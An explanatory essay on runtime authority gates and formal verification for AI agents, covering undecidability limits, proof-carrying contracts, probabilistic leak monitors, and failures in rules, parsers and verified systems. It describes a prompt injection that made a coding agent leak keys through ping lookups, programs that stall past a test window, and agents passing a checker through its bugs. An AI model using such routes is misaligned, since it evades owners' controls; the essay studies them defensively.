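An authority gate checks one action at a time. But some agents write whole programs, and an owner may want to know before running one that it will never do anything forbidden. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies a gatekeeper that reads the program and has no time limit. Each verdict must come with a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check. A rulebook is a finite set of rules for accepting these certificates, and it is sound if it never certifies a program wrongly.

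Take the rule "never send money to this account", and let $B(p,t)$ mean that program $p$ sends money there within its first $t$ steps. The program complies if

$$\forall t\; \neg B(p,t).$$

One value of $t$ is enough to prove a violation, so the gatekeeper can eventually confirm every violation by running the program. Compliance must hold for every $t$, and Pérez-Acle proves that no sound rulebook can certify all the programs that comply.

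The proof uses the halting problem. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it and sends the money if it ever finishes. This program complies exactly when the computation never finishes. A rulebook that certified every compliant program could therefore be used to confirm that a computation runs forever whenever it does. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can do this.

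Pérez-Acle gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not such a sum. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians had found no counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The program passed all the tests, which ran for up to a million steps, but certifying it would require a proof of the conjecture.

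Even if Goldbach's conjecture were settled, any sound rulebook would still fail to certify some safe programs. For any such rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't certify this program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is only a fixed amount longer than the rulebook's certificate checker.

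Two other rules are harder still: a program's published output must not depend on a secret, and a program must eventually answer every request. For either rule, no rulebook can certify every compliant program, and none can confirm every violation. The second rule has the same open-ended form as "every payment is eventually confirmed".

A time limit makes all these questions answerable, since the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must run for roughly the whole time limit on some programs. In the worst case, then, checking in advance is no faster than running the program in a sandbox.

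An authority gate can still enforce the prohibition by letting the Goldbach program run and refusing the transfer if the program attempts it. The theorem limits verdicts given in advance, and the gate doesn't need one because it checks each action when the program attempts it.

### A list that is good enough

A gatekeeper doesn't have to recognise every safe program. It may be enough to admit the programs that the owner needs. Let $O$ be the programs that the gatekeeper must admit, $P$ all the programs that comply, and $A$ the programs that it actually admits. It does its job if

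$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can do this and always reach a verdict if and only if some set $A$ between $O$ and $P$ has a membership test that always finishes. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, it needs only a test that eventually confirms the members of $A$. In the simplest example, the required programs only load a number and return it. They are all safe, and the gatekeeper can recognise them from their text.

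The Linux kernel already uses this approach. It accepts small extension programs only if a component called the eBPF verifier can show that they are safe, and it rejects the rest, including some that are harmless. A cruder list excludes more safe programs. In Pérez-Acle's tests on small artificial machines, a list that admitted only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere covered 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three internal states and 47.3 percent of those with five.

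The impossibility theorem also does not show how often a gatekeeper will meet a difficult program. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent broke the prohibition. Watching the first 8 steps missed up to 30.2 percent of the violations among the longest programs, but watching 128 steps missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". An attacker who knows the length of the test can make the program wait until the test ends before breaking the prohibition. The random programs also had little in common with the code that agents write, so the 1.6 percent figure cannot be used to estimate the risk in practice.

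### Making the agent supply the proof

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* requires the agent to show that its actions comply by attaching a formal proof to each tool call. A program called the Airlock checks the proof before it runs the call. Checking a proof is routine, even when finding it is hard. This division of labour dates from the 1990s, when researchers proposed that programs should come with proofs of their own safety.

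Let $C(s)$ mean that state $s$ satisfies the contract, and let $v$ be the part of the state that the agent can see. The tool's model $D(i,s,s')$ lists every state $s'$ that the system might pass through when the tool runs with input $i$ from state $s$. In its basic form, the agent has to prove that

$$\forall s\;\big[\text{View}(s)=v \wedge C(s)\big] \Rightarrow \forall s'\;\big[D(i,s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')\big].$$

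From every compliant state that fits what the agent can see, everything the tool might do must also comply. The agent must also prove that the model covers the call, since a call with no modelled outcomes would satisfy this requirement automatically. Alglave and Cousot's condition on sound guards has the same form, because an action passes only if it is acceptable in every case the hidden information allows.

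In the example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the statement to prove is false and the Airlock rejects the call. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock rejects that call too because the statement to prove is again false. The Airlock does not need to recognise the conflict of interest or the prompt injection to reject these calls.

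For a simple cap, the proof is one line of arithmetic and adds little to an ordinary gate. The method is more useful when the owner can say what must stay true but would struggle to list every permitted action. For example, with a total budget and uncertain fees, the agent can choose the amounts and order of payments as long as it proves each time that the total stays within the limit. The method can even enforce a constraint that no program can decide in general, because the Airlock only checks proofs.

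The gate also blocks safe calls that come without a proof. For example, a call that was safe only if Goldbach's conjecture were true would have to wait for a proof of the conjecture. Pérez-Acle classifies proof-carrying code as a checkable list that leaves out infinitely many safe programs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* has no measurements yet of how often agents find the proofs they need in time, or what resources that takes.

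The contract replaces "eventually" with a deadline. The Airlock holds 300 euros and pays the agency if the agent proves within 30 days that the hotel bookings are confirmed and the visa has been granted. Otherwise, it refunds the family. This determines who gets the money, but the trip may still not happen.

Judgments such as the hotel rating still come from a model. The parties agree on a model and a prompt, which the paper calls an expert, and treat its verdict as true. The Airlock records the verdict, so the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a better verdict. A misleading hotel description could still get a high rating, and the proof based on that rating would be valid. Under a contract like this, Ray's email rule would become "never send an email that the expert flags as containing personal information". The Airlock could enforce that rule exactly, but the expert would still miss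 as many violations as before.

### Putting a limit on the risk of a violation

In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) keep the judge's uncertainty in the calculation instead of turning each score into a yes or no. In one of their examples, an agent tries to send an outside service some text based on two messages. A classifier gives the first message a 45 percent chance of referring to a confidential client and the second a 25 percent chance. With a threshold of 50 percent, both count as "no" and the gate allows the call, even though the chance that at least one refers to the client could be as high as 70 percent.

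The monitor uses the separate error rates to compute the highest probability of a violation that any correlation between the errors could produce. It blocks the action if this probability reaches the owner's limit. Suppose file A has a 90 percent chance of containing sensitive data and file B has a 20 percent chance. The agent runs A through a redaction tool that fails 10 percent of the time, combines the result with B and emails it to a supplier. The email leaks sensitive data if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction fails.

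In the worst case, every redaction failure happens when A is sensitive, which gives 10 percent, and none of these failures coincides with B being sensitive. The total is $0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30$. If all the events were independent, the probability would be

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.2 - (0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.272.$$

A monitor that blocks at 30 percent would stop the email if it used the worst-case calculation and allow it if it assumed independence. The gap between the two estimates can be much larger. Running the same redaction tool twice would cut its failure rate from 10 percent to 1 percent if the runs were independent, but a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again.

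The exact calculation becomes unmanageable as the number of facts grows, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it. On command sequences from two agent benchmarks, the approximation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average and flagged every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit. A calculation that assumed independence flagged 60 to 92 percent of those actions, depending on the benchmark and the limit. The researchers generated the error rates at random and treated the exact worst-case result as correct. The experiment is good evidence for the approximation, but it did not measure how many real leaks the monitor would prevent.

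The bound is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it, which an engineer estimates by running each tool on test examples with known answers. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that an attacker cannot affect when a tool fails. They suggest that this is reasonable if the tool reads only trusted text or is robust to the changes an attacker can make, but they leave testing the assumption to others. It is a strong assumption for an assistant that reads strangers' emails. Ray increased misses with 16 tokens, and a bound calculated from the old rates would no longer hold after that increase.

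The monitor also needs a model of what each tool does to sensitive data. This is easy for a command that copies a file, but agents often write new scripts as they work, and nobody can model those in advance. On long tasks, the worst-case probability can reach 100 percent even when each error rate is small. The monitor then has to block the action or ask a person to approve it.

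## When the gate enforces the wrong rule

Bhattarai and Vu's theorem leaves open whether a gate's rules match what its owner wants. Let $H$ be the set of actions the owner would want to stop and $D$ the set the gate denies. The gate allows the harmful actions in $H \setminus D$, because no rule denies them, and blocks useful work in $D \setminus H$.

### Missing, over-broad and mistaken rules

In April 2026, attackers took over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts through Meta's AI-assisted account recovery service. According to an essay published by O'Reilly, they requested a routine recovery and gave their own email address. The system sent the password reset link there because no step checked that the address belonged to the account. The essay describes the system as "doing exactly what it was designed to do". The system needed a rule that compared the new address with the one on file.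 Sending a code to the new address first would not have helped, because it would have proved only that the attacker could read mail there.

A rule can also permit too much. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran `ping` without approval. `ping` tests whether another computer is reachable. If the command contains a name instead of a numeric address, `ping` first looks the name up, and that lookup can reach an attacker's server. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which hidden text in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and send them out as part of such a lookup. The rule allowed `ping` with any argument, though a short list of permitted hosts would probably have met most needs. At least six of the eleven attacks on agents that the paper classifies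 involved more permission than the task required.

Other rules rest on a false belief about the world. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, discuss American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly on 12 May 1997. A monitor checked for faults in a data bus, which carries readings between the aircraft's electronic systems. Its designers considered a roll rate above 40 degrees per second implausible, so the monitor treated any such reading as evidence of a faulty bus. The stalled aircraft was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset the bus, and the pilots' displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

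That monitor met its requirement, so checking its code against the requirement would not have exposed the error, and neither would reading the requirement for gaps or loose wording. Finding the error took knowledge of how a stalled A300 moves. Littlewood and Rushby add that such a rule may match reality on some demands and not on others, so engineers should measure the match as a reliability. A gate can therefore fail on some demands even if its code is flawless.

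### Small payments that exceed a budget

A series of acceptable steps can have an unacceptable result. Suppose a gate blocks any payment above 100 dollars, but the owner wants to spend at most 500 dollars a month. If the agent makes six payments of 90 dollars in one month, the gate allows each one and the owner spends 540 dollars.

Lowering the limit on single payments is a poor remedy. If the agent can make up to $N$ payments a month, the limit protects a monthly budget of $B$ only if it is no higher than $B/N$. With a 500-dollar budget and 50 possible payments, the limit would have to be 10 dollars, and the gate would refuse a 90-dollar bill even in a month when the owner had spent nothing.

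A rule over the history of payments avoids this by checking the total spent so far this month. The first five payments bring the total to 450 dollars, so the gate refuses the sixth payment of 90 but would still allow one of 50. Ray's daily cap also checks a running total, but it keeps a separate one for each recipient. With a cap of 500 dollars per recipient, an agent can still send 5,000 dollars in total by paying ten recipients 500 each. To limit the total loss, an owner needs a second counter that covers all recipients.

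The same problem arises with information. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. It needs both permissions for its work, but the sequence may be a leak. Ordinary access control grants or withholds each permission without regard to what the agent did before. Kaptein and colleagues instead define a policy as a function

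$$\pi(\text{agent},\ \text{steps so far},\ \text{proposed step},\ \text{state of the organisation}),$$

which returns the probability that the proposed step would violate a rule. Access control is then the special case that ignores the steps so far. For the budget rule, the function returns only 0 or 1, and the running total is all it needs from the history.

The history may have to cover more than one agent. In another of the paper's examples, a bank keeps its advisers and its traders apart. An advisory agent reads confidential documents about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent. The trading agent's answer may contain related information, which the advisory agent then holds alongside the deal data. Each agent has stayed within its own permissions, so a gate that keeps a separate record for each agent detects no violation. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments.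 Two of its three authors are affiliated with a vendor, Kyvvu, but the examples don't depend on any product.

Keeping the record correct takes care even for a simple budget. Suppose the total stands at 400 dollars and two agents each request 90 dollars at the same moment. If the gate checks both requests before it updates the total, it allows both and the total reaches 580. To prevent this, the gate has to reserve the money when it approves a payment, then release it if the payment fails.

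Delegation needs its own rules. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) requires that an agent called by another agent never works under looser restrictions than its caller. Its tools, budget and access to memory cannot exceed the caller's, and it inherits any requirement for human approval. If an agent calls several others, they must either draw on one shared budget or divide the caller's budget among them. Otherwise, an agent with 500 dollars could give three agents 400 dollars each, since each allowance is smaller than its own.

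Tripathi and colleagues list what can change at each step: the remaining budget, the memory the agent may use, the approvals it has, the evidence available for an audit, and the state of any saved output. A gate that uses an old copy of any of these may apply the right rule to outdated information. In their evaluation, agents completed 86.9 percent of their tasks, and the system intervened on 94.8 percent of the events that violated policy, leaving about one in twenty without intervention.

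Some harms appear only over a long period. The O'Reilly essay describes a hypothetical agent that may offer departing customers a discount of up to 15 percent and learns to offer the full 15 percent every time. Each offer complies with the rule, but across a thousand conversations the company's profit disappears. The essay suggests a check that triggers when an agent's average discount over seven days exceeds 14.5 percent. This check runs after the discounts have gone out, so it limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. To prevent the loss, the owner would need to add a rule in advance that caps the total cost of the discounts.

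### The fuel emergency of February 2005

On 8 February 2005, a Virgin Atlantic Airbus A340-600 left Hong Kong for London with 311 people on board. About eleven hours later, one of its four engines stopped for lack of fuel, although the aircraft still carried more than 25 tonnes. *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (Barnett, 2007) describes the investigation by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch.

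Each engine on this aircraft draws fuel from its own tank in the wing. Other tanks in the centre, the outer wings and the tail hold the rest of the fuel, which pumps move into the engine tanks during the flight. Two computers manage the transfers. Each continuously rates its own health from 0 (best) to 7 (worst). The healthier computer becomes the master, and only the master can command the pumps and valves.

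Both computers had failed at the gate in Hong Kong, and the crew had reset them. One reported a fault again just after take-off, and this time a reset did not work. Crews on this type of aircraft saw such faults on about half their flights, and the warning required no action, so the crew continued the flight.

At 19:34 UTC, about three hours after take-off, automatic transfer stopped. The master was still computing which valves should open, but the outputs that carried its commands to the pumps and valves had failed, as had its data connections to the aircraft's warning computers. The second computer should have taken over but did not. According to Barnett, it had probably given itself an even worse health rating. The surviving records could not confirm this, and both computers later passed their bench tests.

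The health scale allowed a computer that could no longer move any fuel to outrank one whose two internal processors disagreed, and so to stay in charge. Multiple failures of the outputs to pumps and valves counted as level 3, and failure of the whole output interface as level 4. A disagreement between the processors counted as level 5, which was a worse rating.

Seven minutes after the transfers stopped, the fuel in engine 1's tank fell below 17,200 kilograms, the level at which fuel should have started to flow from the centre tank, which still held 5,312 kilograms. The crew should have received a warning then and several more over the next seven hours, including one for low fuel, but all of them had to travel over the master's dead connections. A separate processor inside the master should have detected that the low-fuel warning had not gone out and shut the master down, but an error in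 that version of the software prevented this.

The aircraft also had a back-up, a device called the fuel data concentrator, which detected low fuel in each engine tank by its own method and signalled this directly to the warning computers. The warning computers were designed to ignore this signal unless both fuel computers had failed. The second fuel computer was still sending data, so they ignored the back-up, as specified. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that this rule may have been meant to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had more sensor data than the back-up.

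The pilots looked at the fuel display six times between the failure and the loss of the engine, for about 12 seconds at most. The total was correct, and no procedure required them to check how the fuel was distributed. Just before 03:30, engine 1 lost power over the Netherlands. When engine 4 began to fail a few minutes later, the captain restored its power by opening the valves that let the engines draw on other tanks. The crew then started to transfer fuel manually. The transfer worked, but they doubted it for several minutes because the arrows that normally confirm a transfer also came from the master. They landed in Amsterdam at 04:10 on three engines, and nobody was hurt.

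Hardware and software faults started the emergency, but because of two rules, they led to fuel starvation without warning. One rule kept the less useful computer in charge, and the other suppressed the back-up warning. The warning computers followed the second rule exactly, so a monitor that compared their behaviour with their requirements would have reported no fault at any point in the flight.

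Littlewood and Rushby argue more generally that critical software usually meets its component requirements, so the remaining faults are often in the requirements themselves or in how the components interact. They recommend monitoring properties from the system's safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is safe. For this aircraft, they propose monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. A false alarm would do little harm, because the pilots would only have to work through a standard checklist.

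Such a monitor could have detected the problem about seven and three-quarter hours before engine 1 lost power. According to the figures in Barnett's report, the statement "while the centre tank holds fuel, the tanks for engines 1 and 4 hold at least 17,200 kilograms" became false at 19:41. But the aircraft already had a warning for almost exactly this condition, and that warning depended on the failed master. The monitor would have needed its own route to the crew as well as the right property to check.

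Barnett recommended that the back-up signal always trigger a warning, whatever the state of the other computers, and that a computer with failed outputs never be the master. Airbus changed the software and wiring in response. European rules required an independent low-fuel warning on smaller aeroplanes and all helicopters, but not on large airliners. The owner of a payments agent could repeat the A340's design by muting a separate spending alert whenever the main gate reports that it is healthy.

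### How many faults begin in the requirements

One emergency cannot show how common such errors are. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) studied the software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft. The sample contained 87 safety-related errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo. Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that had made the mistake more likely.

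About half of the safety-related errors, 52 percent on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo, involved functions that existed but behaved incorrectly. These errors, along with missing operations and wrong limits, arose mainly because developers had failed to recognise or understand a requirement. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of all these. The rest also matter for gates, because a programmer can misread a correct rule. Errors at the interfaces between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often software developers and systems engineers.

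Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* examines 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in aerospace, in which software failed in use. Extra code could have prevented 22 of them (40 percent), and it was usually missing because nobody had anticipated the situation. Only about nine (16 percent) were traditional programming errors, and none came from a compiler or an operating system. In 85 percent of the incidents, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping, so a check that detected only crashes would have missed most of them.

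Prokop acknowledges that these categories involve hindsight. Almost any accident looks preventable once someone knows which line of code to add. In 2007, F-22 fighters on their first overseas deployment had a software failure as they crossed the international date line. Prokop doubts that a requirement to "consider crossing the international date line" was the realistic remedy, and suggests that a test under flight conditions might have found the error more easily. Tests derived only from the requirements cannot reveal a situation the requirements leave out.

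Industrial control systems show a similar pattern. Britain's Health and Safety Executive analysed 34 incidents, and FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports the primary causes:

| Primary cause | Share of 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
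| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

A perfect proof that each system's design and code matched its specification would have removed the primary cause of at most 15 percent of these incidents. This figure is only a rough guide to agents. The analysis dates from 1995, although HSE kept it unchanged in *Out of control* (2003) and considered its lessons still valid.

All three studies also count only errors that someone found, and they report shares of a total, not rates. If testing removes most coding errors before release, most of the remaining errors will be specification errors, even if those are rare. A very safe system can therefore have a high share of specification errors. The shares still show where more work is likely to help, which for a gate whose code already has a proof is mostly in the rules.

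### From a request to a rule

The rules are harder to write for an agent than for a phone app. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent receives new tasks in ordinary language, and a task can change during the conversation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes reliably translating such requests into formal policy as an open research problem.

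The request "pay my usual bills this month" could be translated into a rule that allows payments to anyone the user has paid in the last three months, up to 20 percent more than the largest earlier payment. This rule blocks the annual insurance bill and permits a second payment to a plumber who came once. Looking back twelve months would allow the insurance payment, but it would also allow payments to every other business the user paid once in the past year. The user has probably never decided what counts as "usual", so the translator has to decide.

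The paper proposes pairing policy generation with formal verification, to prove that each policy enforces the intended constraints. This works when the constraint is already formal. A solver can check that a generated policy never permits a payment above the monthly budget, but it can't check whether the policy captures what the user meant by "usual", because the proof would need a formal statement of that meaning, and producing that statement is the original problem.

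Direct measurements of translation errors are scarce. The tests of Progent's model-written rules and of the airline gates are only indirect evidence, because they measure how the rules perform on particular benchmarks, not the share of rules that a model or a programmer gets wrong. A rule that no test case exercised could be wrong without affecting the results.

*NOMOS* replays old transcripts through a new gate, which can reveal a rule that blocks ordinary work but not one that permits a harmful action absent from the transcripts.

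An action can be within a correct limit and still not be what the user asked for. In the O'Reilly essay's example, a customer writes to cancel a subscription but receives a 15 percent discount instead, and the subscription continues. The discount is within the permitted limit, so a gate that checks limits allows it. The essay's remedy is a separate classifier that compares the action with the customer's message and stops it if they conflict. This may catch many such cases, but the decision then depends again on a judge that can make mistakes.

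### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the most ambitious attempt to deal with these problems by proof. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may bound the probability of a violation instead of ruling one out.

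An authority gate with a list of permitted actions can forbid a payment above 500 dollars. The proposal would go further by letting an owner forbid an outcome, such as bankruptcy, and using the world model to predict which actions would lead to it. In principle, this covers the six small payments and the two-step leak without a separate rule for each.

It also makes the proof depend on the world model. If the verifier shows that the chance of an unacceptable outcome is at most $\varepsilon$ according to the model, then the chance of harm in reality satisfies

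$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + P(\text{the world model or the specification is wrong in a way that matters}).$$

The verifier can make $\varepsilon$ arbitrarily small, but it does not affect the second term. Andrew Dickson raised this objection in an August 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson argued that a proof is about symbols, and that our models of physical things such as the human body are too rough for a proof about the model to be a strong guarantee about the world.

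Supporters of the approach answer that a world model can allow for a wide range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen, provided the proof covers all of them. A monitor can also check events against the model during use and switch to a simple, safe fallback when something happens that the model excludes. Engineers already build bridges this way, with approximate models and generous safety margins.

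This answer works well where a safe fallback exists. A payments agent, for example, can stop paying and wait for its owner. It is harder to apply where there is no safe fallback, as on Flight 903. The monitor there also detected a reading outside the expected range and switched to a standard response, but that response blanked the pilots' displays at the worst moment. Someone has to show that the fallback is safe in exactly the situations the model doesn't cover.

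The main issue is therefore how much of the world the model has to describe. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) has the same three parts on a small scale: a model of each tool, a contract and a program that checks proofs. A model of a payment tool can be nearly exact, because people built the tool to follow written rules. A model of how a new drug or a persuasive message will affect millions of people cannot be anywhere near as exact. If a proof relied on such a model, confidence in the system would rest mostly on confidence in the model.

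## Bugs, bypasses and the parts a proof takes for granted

Even if the payments assistant's owner has written exactly the right rules, a forbidden transfer can go through when the gate's code misreads a request, the computer corrupts a stored total, or the assistant reaches the bank by another route. Bhattarai and Vu's theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it applies only to a gate that is correctly implemented and checks every action.

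Bhattarai and Vu recommend running the tool adapters in strict sandboxes and formally verifying the parser and the policy engine. All of this software still depends on credentials, an operating system, hardware and cryptography.

### From the parser to the hardware

The parser turns the text of a request into the action that the gate checks. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a parsing flaw in Verdi, a system that keeps copies of the same data on several servers. Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but it also treated them as separators when they appeared inside a command's data. A client could therefore send one request that the server carried out as several. A payments gate with the same flaw could check a request as one transfer but carry it out as two.

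The policy engine applies the rules, but a compiler must first translate its source code into instructions the processor can run. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a case that the developers of Native Client, Google's sandbox for untrusted programs, found. After a routine cleanup, the code shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places. C doesn't define the result of such a shift, so the compiler was free to do anything. It turned a sandbox safety check into an instruction that did nothing, though the check was still visible in the source code.

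Labels can go wrong when information changes form. Bhattarai and Vu describe an agent that helps a research group with crystallography experiments. The agent learns one member's methods and writes them into notes the whole group shares. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent's summary reveals unpublished research. This agent uses no labels, but a labelled system would leak in the same way if it marked the new notes as public within the group.

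An adapter turns an approved request into a real call, and that call may not do what the gate approved. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) tested several checks on a coding agent's requests to write files. One check only compared the requested path with a list of permitted locations. It allowed all 12 test cases that used a symbolic link, a file that redirects the computer to another location, so the agent could have written outside the permitted area. A gate that followed each link before deciding blocked all 12.

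Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, let whoever holds them act without going through the gate. Zabolotnii's gate was supposed to stop the agent from writing credentials into files. It missed seven, which were inside connection addresses or configuration settings, or split across several lines.

Zabolotnii first tested the gate on 87 forbidden changes from a collection built for the study. Seven got through, and after improvements to the gate, none did. A model from another vendor then wrote 79 forbidden changes from the stated policy, without seeing the gate. Of the 62 that the gate's detectors were meant to catch, 16 got through, or 26 percent. Zabolotnii concludes that the earlier perfect scores measured "the gate's own vocabulary, not its coverage". The cases were invented, so the 26 percent doesn't estimate the failure rate in real use, but it is a good reason to distrust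 a perfect score on a builder's own tests.

When a Verdi server restarts after a crash, it reloads its saved data from a file on disk. Fonseca and colleagues found that if a temporary error kept the operating system from opening the file, perhaps because too many other files were open, Verdi treated the file as missing. The server then answered requests as if it had no saved data. A payments gate with this fault could restart with every recipient's total at zero and allow the full daily cap a second time.

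Hardware can change a number that the software stored correctly. Suppose a recipient has received 400 dollars today, and a cosmic ray flips one bit of that total in memory. In binary, 400 is 256 + 128 + 16, so losing the largest bit leaves 144. With a cap of 500, the gate would then allow another 356 dollars, for a total of 756. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, a guide to the proof of an operating-system kernel, gives cosmic rays as an example of an event the proof's predictions don't cover, and traditional testing doesn't help against them either.

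### A weakness in shared cryptography

Gates can use cryptography to confirm who sent a request, check that an approval is genuine and protect the connection to the bank. Much of it relies on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

In a joint statement on 5 December, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that this kind of assumption had failed for some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses "have always existed", so any gate that relied on the affected cryptography was less secure than its builders believed. Fixing the gate's code would not help, because every correct implementation of a weak algorithm has the same weakness.

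The companies name no algorithms and give no methods in the statement, so the effect of the weaknesses on any particular gate is unknown. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which use different mathematics. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards several years from now but are aiming to finish in the first half of 2027 instead.

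While a parsing bug in one company's gate affects only the companies that use that code, a broken signature scheme could affect every system that uses it. An attacker might forge both the approval that a gate requires and the signature on the audit log that should expose the fraud. It is not public whether the new weaknesses allow any forgery.

Anthropic and OpenAI write that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Anderson considered this kind of evidence inconclusive for operating systems, but a gate that checks signatures still relies on it, even when there is a complete proof of the gate's code.

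### Random tests of C compilers

Tests of formally verified software give some idea of which faults remain after a proof. Yang and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers, which translate C code into processor instructions. Their tool, Csmith, generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. This works only if each program has a single correct result, so the programs had to avoid 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined, and their results could not depend on another 52 that the standard leaves to the compiler.

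The researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

One of the 11 was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof of much of its code. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in an unproved part of the front end, which reads and interprets the source program. In one case, the compiled program evaluated −1 ≤ 1 as false. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert's developers had assumed that a separate program, the assembler, would reject any number that was too large, and it did. The researchers also found a handful of crashes.

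Csmith found bugs in the middle end of every other compiler, the part that rewrites programs to make them run faster. It found none in CompCert's middle end, which the proof covers. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and by early 2011 its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong code. CompCert's main developer had by then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly because of the earlier bug reports.

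This is strong evidence for the features that Csmith exercised. The programs it generated contained no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, so they didn't test how CompCert handles those.

### Three verified distributed systems

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading and testing three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, which follow a protocol to keep their answers consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs:

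| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server applies the same update twice |
| Specification | 2 | Engineers can disable the removal of duplicate requests, and the proof still passes |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tools approve an incorrect program |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the linking code made servers crash or hang. One of these crashes happened in code that a tool had generated from the proved part of Verdi. When a server came back online more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed the missing requests ran out of the memory reserved for it. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

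A bug in IronFleet's build tool made it approve any program, including one that asserted a falsehood, when the software that searches for proofs crashed. That software crashed because its package contained incompatible libraries. The verifier then produced one message with its usual count of errors and another that reported the crash, but the build tool stopped reading after the first.

False approvals are a greater danger when an AI system writes both the code and the proof, as the coding agents did in *The Prover Is the Judge*. A human developer would probably come across a bug in the checker by accident, but an agent that keeps trying until the checker approves its work could settle on an attempt that passes only because of the bug. Fonseca and colleagues similarly warned in 2017 that the correctness of verification tools matters even more if the programmer is an adversary. The main seL4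 proof uses Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant designed so that people have to trust only a small amount of code. A separate small program can also recheck its proofs.

The absence of protocol bugs in the proved systems is the study's best evidence for the value of proof, because the researchers looked specifically for such bugs. They also examined a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. A single mistake is enough to make unproved code violate a property, but proved code can violate a proved property only if the specification or the verifier also contains a mistake that hides the one in the code.

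The remaining bugs were also easier to look for because most were in or around the specification, the linking code and the auxiliary tools, which typically came to only a few hundred lines. The researchers built a set of tests for these parts that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. IronFleet had the least unproved code of the three systems and no bugs in its linking code.

How much a proof reduces the total number of bugs depends on how much of the system it covers. The 12 protocol bugs were only about 2 percent of the 555 bugs in the sample from the four unproved systems. Storage and management tools accounted for 70 percent. The three research systems lacked many of these features, so the researchers warn against comparing the two groups' total bug counts. A payments gate with a short, proved policy engine and forty unproved adapters could likewise have most of its bugs outside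 the proof.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

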